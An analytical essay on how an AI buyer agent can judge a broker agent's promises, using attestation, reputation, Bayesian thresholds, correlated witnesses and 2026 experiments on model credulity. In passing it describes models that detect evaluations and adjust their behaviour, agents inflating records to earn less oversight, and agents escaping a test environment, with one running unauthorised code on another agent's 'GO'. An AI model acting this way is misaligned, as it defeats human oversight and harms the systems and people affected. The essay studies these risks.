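Testing every broker this way would be expensive, so buyers might share the results, but they would then have to trust the tester. Mittal's solution is an attester that works like a notary. It states which public test it ran and with which random seed, and publishes a signed transcript that others can reproduce, but it does not vouch for the agent. A public log keeps every attestation, so an attester cannot quietly withdraw an embarrassing one. The attester can also post a bond, which goes to a harmed customer if someone repeats the test and finds that the attester inflated the result.

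The broker could bribe the attester. Mittal replies that buyers can repeat some of the tests, compare several attesters, and stop relying on one whose predictions turn out too favourable. If they distrust all attesters, they can go back to testing brokers themselves, which costs more but leaves them no worse off than before. Mittal concedes that collusion can still pay until buyers have seen enough results to notice it.

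An attester can also favor the broker without faking any results. Suppose the attester runs 200 tests in which a rival offers 5% more, and the broker keeps the reservation every time. Anyone who repeats the tests gets the same result, but the buyer is worried about a bid 30% higher. Mittal acknowledges that a public log would not expose this kind of selection. Buyers could reduce the problem by choosing the cases themselves after the owner has committed to a version of the broker. This would also stop the owner from training the broker on the published test.

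Language models make the notary's work harder to check. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) explains that commercial models may give different outputs to the same input even when the caller turns off deliberate randomness and fixes the seed. Someone who repeats a test therefore has to compare rates instead of transcripts. A broker that resells 1% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting through 200 tests without reselling, so two resales in a repeat would not prove that the attester lied about seeing none, though forty would be hard to explain any other way.

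Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can detect evaluations and adjust their performance. An honest notary could then certify behaviour that customers will not see. Tests that look like ordinary business reduce this risk, but the more a test relies on real reservations and money, the harder it is for others to repeat.

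### Records built from easy cases

A reputation records how an agent has behaved in ordinary dealings rather than in tests. Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as one party's private judgement about whether that history is good enough for a particular job. The same record might justify relying on the broker for a practice run but not for a deadline the buyer cannot miss.

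The broker can also influence what goes into its record. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A broker that takes reservations only for Sunday nights, when nobody else wants the capacity, could honor 500 of them without ever having to turn down a better bid. All the entries would be genuine, so storing them on a ledger that nobody can alter wouldn't make the record less misleading. The scheme Tomašev and colleagues describe also gives agents with a high reputation more freedom and less oversight, so an inflated record could reduce the checks that might expose it.

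Their remedy is to replace a single score with a portfolio of signed credentials for specific kinds of work. A useful credential for the broker would certify that it kept a reservation when someone offered at least 20% more. The customer who received the block cannot certify this alone, because it probably never saw the other bid, so the rejected bidder would also have to sign. The two signatures would show that the higher bid was made and that the broker still kept the reservation.

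The owner could still invent the rival and have it make a bid for the broker to refuse. Requiring a deposit from bidders would not help much, since the owner would be paying itself. The credential is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the rival is independent. Mittal raises the same problem of false identities and mutual recommendations, and adds that reputation systems tend to favour whoever joined first.

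Because a record may describe a model that the owner has since replaced, Mittal proposes that evidence expire after a set time, and immediately when a provider changes the model behind its service. Immediate expiry requires the provider to report the change or someone else to detect it.

The stakes matter too. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 analysis of how advanced AI systems might make believable commitments, points out that most agents would prefer to be honest while little is at stake, whatever they would do later. If the stakes keep rising, a good record could be preparation for one profitable betrayal. A reader replied that this problem limits itself, because if people stop treating honesty in small matters as evidence, dishonest agents have less reason to fake it, and it becomes better evidence again. Neither argument settles how much a particular record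 is worth, but a broker that kept 50 reservations despite offers of an extra $10 has shown little about whether it would refuse an extra $10,000.

### Can a signed claim contain a counterfactual?

Agents could also attach evidence to each statement they make. In Pramāṇa, a format Kadaboina proposes for this, an agent labels each claim as a measurement, an inference, an analogy or a citation, and attaches the source. A verification procedure then returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". None of the four labels is specifically for claims about what an agent would do, but the broker could try to use each of them for its assurance.

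| Type of claim | What the broker could submit | What verification would check |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "In 200 tests with a 30% higher bid, I kept the reservation 198 times." | Whether the test log contains these figures |
| Inference | "The booking rule rejects bids for reserved blocks, and this block is reserved, so a higher bid would fail." | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises |
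| Analogy | "Last month I kept a similar reservation when someone offered 25% more." | How similar the two cases are, by a chosen measure |
| Citation | "My published policy is to honour reservations." | Whether the source contains the quoted words |

An inference is the best replacement for the report, because a general rule can apply to cases that have never come up. A theorem prover also gives the same result every time it checks the inference. But the proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the rule. The buyer needs separate evidence that the rule is in force, such as an attested fingerprint of the booking software, and that nobody can override it.

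A measurement can cover tests with similar bids but not a bid that has not arrived, so the buyer must judge whether Wednesday will resemble the tests. An analogy at least makes that comparison explicit. But the format lets a broker leave out the similarity score, and the claim then counts as verified if the calculation produced any score at all, so a poor analogy could pass. Kadaboina recommends that regulated businesses refuse analogies without a recorded score, and the buyer should do the same.

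A citation is the riskiest type for a careless buyer. Kadaboina allows an agent to cite itself as the source for a claim about its own abilities, and describes this as weak grounding. If the broker cited itself for its assurance, verification would confirm only that the broker had given the assurance. The buyer would have no new evidence, even though the assurance would now be marked "verified". Kadaboina does not present the format as a way to tell whether an agent is well-behaved. The format also does not prevent an agent from inventing a source on a site it controls, although it preserves a record that could expose this later.

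The format can record the evidence behind a counterfactual, but not the counterfactual itself. A fifth type could include the condition, the promised action, the agent's version and the claim's expiry date. Verification would return "unverifiable" until the condition arose, unless the claim came with a proof from the code.

### What the 2020 analysis got right

*Commitment and credibility* doubted that AI systems would be able to read each other at all, though early writers on AI safety had often imagined agents inspecting each other's source code. It expected advanced systems to come from large-scale training and to be as opaque to each other as human brains are. That expectation has held up well for the models themselves. In 2025, Lin and colleagues gave much the same reason for not feeding one network's weights into another.

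The analysis did not account for how good opaque systems would become at writing and reading transparent ones. It discussed simple automatic devices that commit an agent to an action, but treated them as unable to represent most interesting contracts. Language models can now write programs for fairly complicated strategies and read programs written by others, and Glass's judges interpreted conditional rules in ordinary prose. This makes it more practical to hand a decision over to something other agents can read. But the analysis's warning about such devices still applies, because the intelligent agent that set up the device may also have arranged a way around it.

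It also considered having a much more capable arbitrator examine agents and certify their intentions. It was pessimistic about how much more capable the arbitrator would need to be, noting that people still could not explain most of the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. One reader objected that researchers have the worm's wiring diagram but not the strengths of its connections, whereas an arbitrator could have a network's exact weights. Access to weights has not solved the problem so far. Karvonen and colleagues tested tools for reading internal activity and found that they did not improve predictions of naturally occurring behaviour.

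Another reader suggested that agents too complex to interpret could still run copies of each other in invented situations, for example to see whether the other would betray them if given the chance. This is now technically easy, but the weak results from invented scenarios suggest that it is less informative than it sounds. A third idea from the comments was that an agent could commit in advance, through a blockchain, to using a particular network for a particular decision. The other side would then need to test only that network, without worrying that the owner might run a different one.

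The analysis predicted that agents would find it easier to prove they would cooperate than to prove they would carry out a threat, because proof often requires effort from the other side. A buyer has good reason to read code or run tests if they might show that the broker would honour a reservation. It has much less reason to help the broker prove that it would carry out a threat, and may do better by refusing to look. The experiments with readable policies cannot test this prediction, because the rules of those games show every policy to the opponent and players cannot refuse to look.

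## Deciding how much to stake on the report

On Monday the buyer must either reserve the block or go to another supplier, whatever evidence it has collected. Suppose the buyer gains 10 by relying on the broker if the assurance is true, because the block is cheap and the search is over. If the assurance is false, Thursday's job fails and the buyer loses 40. Going to a more expensive supplier that cannot cancel counts as 0. These figures are illustrative, as are the other payoffs and probabilities in the buyer's calculations.

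If p is the probability that the assurance is true, relying on it is worth 10p − 40(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture from the early 1980s, treats every decision to trust as a bet of this kind. Someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk should place the bet if

p/(1 − p) > L/G

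where L is the possible loss and G the possible gain. Here L/G is 40/10, so the buyer needs odds better than 4 to 1. The threshold depends on the deal as well as the broker. If a failure on Thursday cost only 10, the buyer could rely on the same assurance at any probability above 0.5, and if it cost 190, the buyer would need more than 0.95.

### What the assurance and a check are worth

Suppose 600 of every 1,000 brokers like this one would honour the reservation. When asked, 95% of those 600 say they would, and so do 90% of the other 400, because they also want the customer. The assurance therefore comes from 570 brokers that would honour the reservation and 360 that would not. Since 570 is 61% of 930, hearing it raises the buyer's belief that this broker would honour the reservation from 0.60 to about 0.61, and the buyer should still go elsewhere.

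Now suppose the buyer can run a check, such as a planted rival bid, that 90% of the faithful brokers and 20% of the others pass. Of the brokers that gave the assurance, 513 faithful ones and 72 unfaithful ones pass. The probability that a broker that passes is faithful is therefore 513/585, or about 0.88, which is high enough for the buyer to rely on the assurance. If the broker fails, the probability is about 0.17.

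The buyer goes elsewhere and gets 0 unless it can check the broker. If it can, it relies on the 585 brokers that pass, gaining 10 from each of 513 and losing 40 on each of the other 72. The average gain over all 930 is about 2.4, which is the most the buyer should pay for the check. The broker's assurance has no value on its own, because the buyer would go elsewhere with or without it, but it raises the value of the check slightly, from 2.2 to about 2.4.

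A weaker check could be worthless. If half the unfaithful brokers passed, a pass would raise the buyer's belief only to 0.74, and the buyer would go elsewhere whatever the result. But two such checks can be worth something together, even though a buyer that considered each separately would reject both. If their errors are independent, passing both raises the belief to 0.84, and the pair is worth about 1.1.

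*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to an agent's own memories. In its example, an agent remembers a customer's address from sixty days ago. The agent can send routine printed documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, so the agent could not decide when to check from any score based on the memory alone.

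They also prove that, as the possible loss grows, the best choice can change from acting without a check to checking, and then to declining without a check. If the buyer's check costs 1, its choices look like this:

| Loss if the assurance is false | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 5 | Rely on the broker without checking |
| About 5 to 58 | Check, and rely on the broker only if it passes |
| Above about 58 | Go elsewhere without checking |

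When the possible loss is large, the check is a waste of money, because a broker that passes still has a 12% chance of being unfaithful. The buyer would need a better check or a smaller stake.

Wang and colleagues built a system that chooses checks this way and tested it on simulated tasks with tools. It used 33.9% fewer resources on checking than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither allowed a harmful action. A policy of always running every check used more resources than either and had a harmful-action rate of 23.67%, so running more checks did not remove the need to judge when to decline. However, the researchers could estimate from training examples how often memories were wrong, while a buyer that has just met a new kind of broker has to guess.

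### Default trust as a starting number

In these calculations, a default right to believe looks like a high prior, and a demand for reasons like a lower one. Suppose a trusting buyer starts with a prior of 0.85 and a sceptical buyer with 0.50, and both face the original deal and check.

| | Sceptical buyer | Trusting buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after the assurance | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Decision without a check | Go elsewhere | Rely on the broker |
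| Belief after a pass | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Belief after a fail | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Most the check is worth | 0.7 | 3.7 |

The burden of proof is the evidence each buyer needs to change its decision. To start relying on the broker, the sceptical buyer needs evidence that is nearly four times as likely to come from a faithful broker as from an unfaithful one. The trusting buyer needs less to stop relying on it, only evidence that is about one and a half times as likely to come from an unfaithful broker as from a faithful one. After the check, the two buyers make the same decision as each other, whatever the result.

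The check is worth more to the trusting buyer because it protects that buyer from the risk of a loss that a sceptic avoids by going elsewhere. Coleman explains that people look for information before trusting because they want to move their estimate well away from the point where the decision could go either way. A buyer exactly at that point, 0.8, should pay up to 5.6 for the check. So a trusting default is no reason to skip a cheap check when the stakes are high.

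Philosophers on both sides could object to this translation. Anti-reductionists such as Emmanuel Smith hold that the default justification comes from the speaker's statement itself. But in the table, nearly all the trusting buyer's confidence comes from its prior, and it would have relied on the broker even if the broker had said nothing, so it is betting on brokers in general rather than taking this one's word. A reductionist could object that a prior of 0.6 does not show where it came from. One buyer might base it on 50 of its own reservations and another on rumours. The calculation gives the same result for both, but reductionists say that only the first buyer has the right kind of reason.

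The calculation also treats trust as a matter of gain and loss. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue in *Trust Versus Rationality*, based on experiments with economic games, that people trust partly because they think they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody would need to trust a person whose help was guaranteed. A full refund can be worth as much to the buyer as an honest broker, but the refund makes trust unnecessary. These omissions matter when asking whether the buyer really trusts or knows, but they matter less to a company deciding whether its agent should reserve a block.

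### Ten agents and one witness

Suppose the buyer asks ten other agents whether the broker keeps its reservations, and all ten say yes. Each would say yes for 90% of faithful brokers and 20% of unfaithful ones, so one answer is as informative as the check. If the buyer treated the answers as independent, it would multiply its odds by 4.5 ten times, reaching odds of more than five million to one that the broker is faithful. But if the ten agents are copies of one model that read the same review and make the same mistakes, the last nine answers add no information, and the buyer's belief should stay at 0.88.

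*Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines two witnesses as independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning what one says doesn't change the probability of what the other will say. Copies that make the same mistakes don't meet this condition.

The buyer may not be able to tell from the reports which case it is in. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, considers two reports that agree, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If one is a copy of the other, the hearer should be 70% confident in them. If they are independent, it should be 84% confident. A hearer that sees only the reports must have the same confidence in both cases, so it will be off by at least seven percentage points in one of them.

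Bara then had a small language model estimate a fictional company's revenue from a memo. With one reading of the memo, a 95% interval contained the true figure 94.0% of the time. When Bara combined 32 readings of the same memo as if they were independent, the interval became much narrower and contained the true figure only 26.3% of the time. The usual correction for m reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ is

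effective number of reports = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

When the model read the same memo several times, its errors had a correlation of 0.719. Errors in the memo itself also affect every reading, which brings the total correlation to about 0.81. At that correlation, ten readings are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and even a million would be equivalent to less than 1.24. The formula for this is exact only for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, so it is a rough guide for yes-or-no answers.

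Treating the readings as independent worked well, however, when the copies had different evidence. With 16 readings of 16 separate memos, the interval contained the true figure 92.7% of the time. So ten copies of one model could be nearly ten witnesses if each had made its own reservation and seen what the broker did when a higher bid came in, but they are closer to one witness if all ten are judging the same review.

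Running a model again does little to change its judgement. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), three runs of GPT-5 mini that differed only in their random seed cited nearly the same papers, with an average correlation of 0.973. Using models from different companies adds less information than the number of models suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and their votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Better models may be no more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset and 60% on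 another, and that this agreement was more common among accurate models.

A buyer who counts each source only once can discard real evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates what three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each report is right 65% of the time. They are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are copies. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol perfectly followed an instruction to count each source once, and their probability estimates got worse. The instruction also worsened the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates in that case, but improved them when the reports were copies.

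The buyer should therefore ask each agent what it saw and where its information came from, and then use the answers. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) varied whether reports came from independent evidence. This shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one.

### What it costs to refuse

At a belief of 0.61, going elsewhere is the right decision, even though 61 of every 100 brokers the buyer turns away would have delivered. Each of those 61 refusals costs the buyer 10. These losses are easy to miss because the buyer's records include broken reservations but not refused ones that would have gone well. A developer who adjusts the buyer after every visible failure will tend to make it too suspicious.

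*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured the harm caused by suspicion in an escape-room game. Four agents each know the answer to one puzzle, and the team needs all four answers for the password. Checking a teammate's puzzle costs a coin. An agent that volunteers a wrong password dies, but if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it was wrong.

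When the scripted agent was always right, four of the six models learned to check less, making roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks than versions of themselves that remembered nothing between games. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7, and had the lowest score in every condition. In the games where the scripted agent sometimes failed, Gemini's survival rate was 43.8%, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.1. Of Gemini's deaths, 99% happened because nobody volunteered and 1% because of a wrong password.

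Chen's rules penalize delay heavily, and indecision caused most of every model's deaths, including 68% of GPT-5.1's. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the two smaller models, so weaker reasoning may explain part of its poor score. A buyer with a week to find capacity has time for more checks than an agent that may die at the end of the round. But if the buyer is still checking brokers on Thursday evening, it will be in much the same position as Chen's agents.

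Suspicion also depended on when failures happened. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the agent that had failed. When the two failures were several games apart, it aimed only 24% at that agent, about what an even spread would give. A broker that fails twice during one power cut could likewise lose more trust than one that fails twice at random times, even though failures during a power cut are weaker evidence of its policy.

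A buyer that is unsure whether to trust the broker can often reduce what it stands to lose instead of choosing between full trust and refusal. Suppose a standby block costs 2 and reduces the loss from a broken reservation from 40 to 8. The buyer then gains 8 if the broker keeps its word and loses 10 if it doesn't, so the probability of the broker keeping its word that would justify relying on it falls from 0.8 to 0.56. A buyer that puts this probability at 0.61 can now rely on the broker without learning anything more about it.

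The buyer can also hedge by starting with a smaller exchange, which provides evidence about the broker. Suppose the buyer reserves a block a tenth of the size, gaining 1 if it arrives and losing 4 if it does not. If this trial is as informative as the earlier check, it costs the buyer about 0.9 on average and provides information worth 2.4, or more if the buyer expects many later deals. But an unfaithful broker may behave well while little is at stake. If 80% of unfaithful brokers deliver the small block, a delivery raises the buyer's belief that the broker is faithful only to 0.64, and the trial isn't worth the cost. The trial would be more informative if the broker received a tempting rival bid.

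The buyer can also pass the risk to someone who knows the broker better. Coleman retells the story of a Norwegian shipowner who needed £200,000 within half an hour because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without payment. He telephoned the London bank Hambros, which asked an Amsterdam bank to pay. The Amsterdam bank paid at once. It did not need to trust the shipowner, because Hambros would owe it the money if he defaulted. Coleman distinguishes a guarantor like Hambros from an adviser, who loses only credibility if the advice is bad. If a third party promises to pay the buyer 30 when the broker fails, and would really pay, the buyer's loss falls from 40 to 10 and its threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. Recommendations, even from ten agents, would not lower the threshold because they do not reduce the buyer's loss.

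### A report about a coin that landed the other way

Some policy reports concern a situation that can no longer arise. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) is the best-known example in decision theory. Omega, a being that predicts people accurately, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. It says that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. You will never meet Omega again.

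Paying now only loses you $100. But if you had chosen a policy before the toss, a policy of paying would have been worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

while a policy of refusing would have been worth nothing. Nesov asks whether you should still pay once you know that the coin landed tails.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains that to act as you would ideally have committed yourself to act, you have to choose a rule for responding to situations, rather than a single action, and evaluate that rule without taking into account what you have since observed. Decision theorists call this updateless reasoning. Someone who considers only what paying will cause from now on should refuse to pay, even if they are certain that Omega is honest.

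Nesov stipulates that Omega is completely honest and trustworthy. Without that stipulation, Omega's account is a stranger's policy report, which you cannot test. Let q be the probability that the account is true, and suppose that if it is false, you still pay $100 after tails but get nothing after heads. The policy of paying then has an expected value of −$50 + $5,000q, so if you choose your policy before the toss, you should choose to pay if q is above 1%.

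The threshold is low only because the promised reward is a hundred times the payment. A swindler could lower it further just by claiming that the reward would have been $1,000,000, which would make paying worthwhile at any probability above 0.01%. To resist this, a hearer has to reduce its confidence in such stories at least as fast as the promised sums rise.

The request is also evidence against Omega's honesty. A swindler can say "tails" every time, so it is twice as likely to ask for money as an honest Omega, which asks only after tails. An agent choosing its policy in advance therefore needs to think that at least about 2% of the beings who might tell this story are honest before it commits to paying. Hearing the request lowers that 2% to about 1%.

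A hearer who can't check a report can still compare it with their own beliefs. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes hearers who use this comparison to revise their opinions of the claim and the speaker at the same time. If someone tells you that the Earth is flat, you may think it very slightly more likely than before, but you will also think the speaker less reliable. This method is risky when hearers never learn whether the reports were true, because a hearer with mistaken beliefs will lose trust in the speakers who could have corrected them.

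McGrew's *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* shows that an unlikely claim need not count against a witness. A report that ticket 4,172 won a fair lottery is improbable only because it is so specific. Even when an unlikely claim does reduce a witness's credibility, the testimony can still make the claim considerably more probable, and an independent witness who agrees can restore the lost credibility. You can never check what Omega would have done for you, but someone whose coin landed heads and who received $10,000 would be a useful witness.

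### A rival who rewards refusal

A commenter on Nesov's post imagined another being, Nomega, who is as honest and as good at prediction as Omega. Nomega never asks you for anything, but gives you $10,000 if you would have refused to pay Omega and nothing if you would have paid. An agent choosing a policy in advance cannot satisfy both beings by treating them differently, because Nomega's reward depends on what the agent would have done if Omega had asked it to pay.

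If you will meet either Omega or Nomega, and n is the probability that it is Nomega, then paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − n) and refusing is worth $10,000 × n. Paying is better if n is below about 33%, so Omega must be more than about twice as likely as Nomega. The ratio is two to one because Omega rewards you only after heads, while Nomega always pays an agent that refuses. If Nomega also tossed a coin before paying, the better choice would be the one that the more likely being rewards, apart from a small adjustment for the $100.

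Nomega matters even more when most strangers with such stories are swindlers. Suppose 2% of them are Omegas and the rest are swindlers who always ask for $100. Paying is then worth about $1 per encounter. If just 0.5% of the strangers are Nomegas instead of swindlers, refusing is worth $50, which is clearly better. The best policy therefore depends on how common Omegas are relative to Nomegas, and nobody has a good way to estimate that because both are very rare.

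Several commenters thought that Nomega was a cheat, because Omega is standing in front of you and you have no evidence that Nomega exists. One argued that "I see Omega" is far more probable than "I see Omega, and Nomega is watching too", so Omega should dominate the choice of policy. But a policy chosen before any encounter cannot use Omega's appearance as evidence that Omegas are more common than Nomegas. If updateless reasoning ignores how the coin landed, its defenders have to explain why it can take Omega's arrival into account.

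Another objection is that an argument like this could justify anything. One commenter added MetaOmega, who pays $10,000 only if Nomega would have paid nothing, and so rewards people who would pay Omega. For every being that rewards refusal, someone can invent another that rewards payment. If the two kinds are equally likely, they roughly cancel out, and the original reason for paying Omega still holds. This is a sensible way to treat beings for whom there is no evidence, but it helps less in a real market, where a hearer may have good evidence that some kinds of speaker are more common than others.

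A deeper difficulty, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), is that choosing a policy in advance makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. The paper also gives a more ordinary version of the mugging, in which Alice receives a high or a low card and may show it. If she shows every low card, an observer who knows this can infer that a hidden card is high. To keep her high cards secret, she has to hide her low ones too, even when showing one would help her at that moment. Similarly, if a broker discloses its resale policy whenever the policy is flattering, its refusal to answer reveals that the policy is unflattering.

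Paying at 1% also faces a practical objection. The calculation treats the share of honest speakers as fixed, but a known policy of paying would attract swindlers. If thousands of copies of an agent handed $100 to anyone who told Omega's story, the share of honest speakers could fall well below 1%.

The threshold is much higher when the promised reward is not much larger than the payment. Suppose a supplier's agent says that costs have risen and asks the buyer for a $100 surcharge, adding that if costs had fallen, it would have paid a $150 rebate to any customer who would have accepted the surcharge had they risen. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, a policy of paying is worth −$50 + $75q, where q is the buyer's confidence in the supplier's account, so the buyer should pay only if q is above two-thirds. The buyer can also ask customers who dealt with the supplier when costs fell whether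 they received the rebate. Next time, it can ask for the arrangement in writing before anyone knows which way costs will move.

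## Testing whether the AI hearer judges reports well

The buyer's calculations assume that it can tell what a piece of evidence is worth. Both sides of the philosophical debate assume a similar ability. Believing reports by default is safe only if the buyer notices reasons for doubt, and requiring positive reasons helps only if it can tell good ones from bad. Experiments from 2026 suggest that language models can often make these judgments when asked, but often fail to make them in the middle of another task.

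### Judging the speaker and judging the message

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. They see vigilance as compatible with trust and opposed only to blind trust. Similarly, people can walk calmly through a crowded street because everyone pays some attention to where the others are going. They also ask how someone who trusted by default could recognise reasons for doubt without already being vigilant.

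Vigilance towards the source means checking whether the speaker is competent and benevolent. The buyer does this when it tests for ignorance and insincerity. Vigilance towards the content means checking whether the message fits what the hearer already believes. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Almost nobody qualifies that young, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief that Gil is a doctor. Similarly, a broker might claim to have kept the reservation in 94% of 40 tests. The buyer can reject this figure without knowing anything about the broker, because 37 successes would be 92.5% and 38 would be 95%.

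### Impossible statistics in a group chat

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models catch errors of this kind. In each trial, a model read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. The model then gave its own estimate. One source, an analyst in the customer scenario, sometimes gave only a number, sometimes described a sound method with valid statistics, impossible ones or none, and sometimes used irrelevant technical jargon. The study tested six models on 2,304 combinations of conditions, in over a million trials.

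In the customer scenario, the impossible version gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400. A sample of that size would give an interval of about 73.3% to 76.7%, nearly sixty times as wide. When the models reviewed this claim by itself, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time.

The models rarely used this ability in the chat. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence on a scale from 0, where the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources, to 1, where it matched the analyst's. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 and 0.48. Averaged over the models, adding impossible statistics to a sound method raised the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

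In the customer scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the interval in 29% of its reasoning traces, but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those. In one trace, it wrote that the interval "seems unrealistically precise", but still gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%. The analyst had said 49%, and the others about 82%.

Telling the models to think critically had no meaningful effect. A checklist that named the exact statistical checks reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Opus 4.5 from 0.67 to 0.28, but it also reduced the influence of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which seems too harsh, because the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics grew from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus 4.5 and widened for the other five models too. But only someone who already knows the flaw could write that checklist.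 When the models were told just to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, only Opus 4.5 improved much.

The sources in this experiment were people and institutions, and their claims were not about themselves. The results probably also apply to a broker that offers test figures alongside other evidence. They are less relevant to a bare statement such as "I would honour your reservation", which contains no numbers to check.

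### Advice from another model

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the speaker, which is closer to the buyer's situation. Six models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best of several sale listings without falling for a scam, and pick the one code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 had the right answers and sent the models suggestions as an outside adviser, with instructions either to help or to mislead.

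Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and misleading advice lowered it to about 31%. Yet when asked to rate each suggested action from −1 to 1, the models gave helpful suggestions an average of 0.54 and misleading ones −0.47. The models could usually tell that a suggestion was bad, but often followed it. The experiment had only 24 tasks, so the percentages are rough.

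Robinson and colleagues then kept the adviser's arguments away from the model's judgement. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends, another rates that action without seeing the advice, and another chooses an action as if there were no adviser. A formula then picks between the two actions. It estimates the adviser's helpfulness, λ, starting at 0.5, and overrides the model's own choice only if λ exceeds the model's usual success rate. With the researchers' settings, a positive rating v changes the first estimate to

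λ = 0.5 + 0.25v²

In a task with a single decision, a model that succeeds 70% of the time would change its mind only if a suggestion were rated above about 0.89. This is a high bar, since helpful suggestions had an average rating of only 0.54.

When the advice was misleading, this method raised the success rate by 36 percentage points, to about 67%, while a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative raised it by 18. But when the advice was helpful, the method lowered the success rate by 17 points, to about 74%. Good advice had raised the models' success rate by 20 points, and they kept less than 3 of them, so the method protected them largely by making them ignore the adviser. A buyer that treated every broker this way would be misled less often but would learn little from honest brokers.

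The method also depends on the hearer being able to judge the suggested action from what it can see, such as a listing or a piece of code. The method could help the buyer judge a recommendation from the broker to cancel the buyer's other reservations. It would help less with a report of what the broker would do, because the buyer cannot see the policy behind the report.

An AI agent can give another agent's message too much authority, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Robinson and colleagues, one agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. But when another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and ran unauthorised code.

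### Whom models believe

Models can learn from a speaker's record, at least when the record is easy to read. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models could use four peers' past answers to broad exam questions to identify the most reliable peer over 90% of the time. On harder science questions, frontier models did so over 85% of the time, and two small models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

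In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how models use their opinion of a speaker. AI agents played Werewolf, a game in which wolves pose as villagers. Forty open-weight models then read the games and rated their suspicion of the accuser and the accused before and after accusations, on a scale from −3 to +3. When a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.94 points if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 if the accuser was a wolf.

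A model that trusts a wolf and a villager equally has little reason to treat their accusations differently, so its apparent gullibility may come from having trusted the wolf in the first place. Accusations from wolves that the model already distrusted are a better test. After these, models with up to 4 billion parameters still became more suspicious of the accused, by 0.30, and less suspicious of the wolf, by 0.56. Models with 30 billion or more became slightly less suspicious of the accused and more suspicious of the wolf, so they were better at discounting a source they distrusted. The experiment did not include the leading closed models, and players in Werewolf expect deception, so the numbers may not apply to a market.

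### Good corrections and empty pressure

A good hearer changes its mind when a challenge is right and holds firm when it is wrong. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured both. They found questions that each of seven models consistently answered correctly or consistently got wrong. A simulated user then argued for a different answer, which was wrong if the model had been right and right if the model had been wrong. If H is the share of right challenges that a model accepts and F is the share of wrong ones, then

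d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling right challenges from wrong ones. A positive c means that it is reluctant to give way, and a negative c means that it gives way easily.

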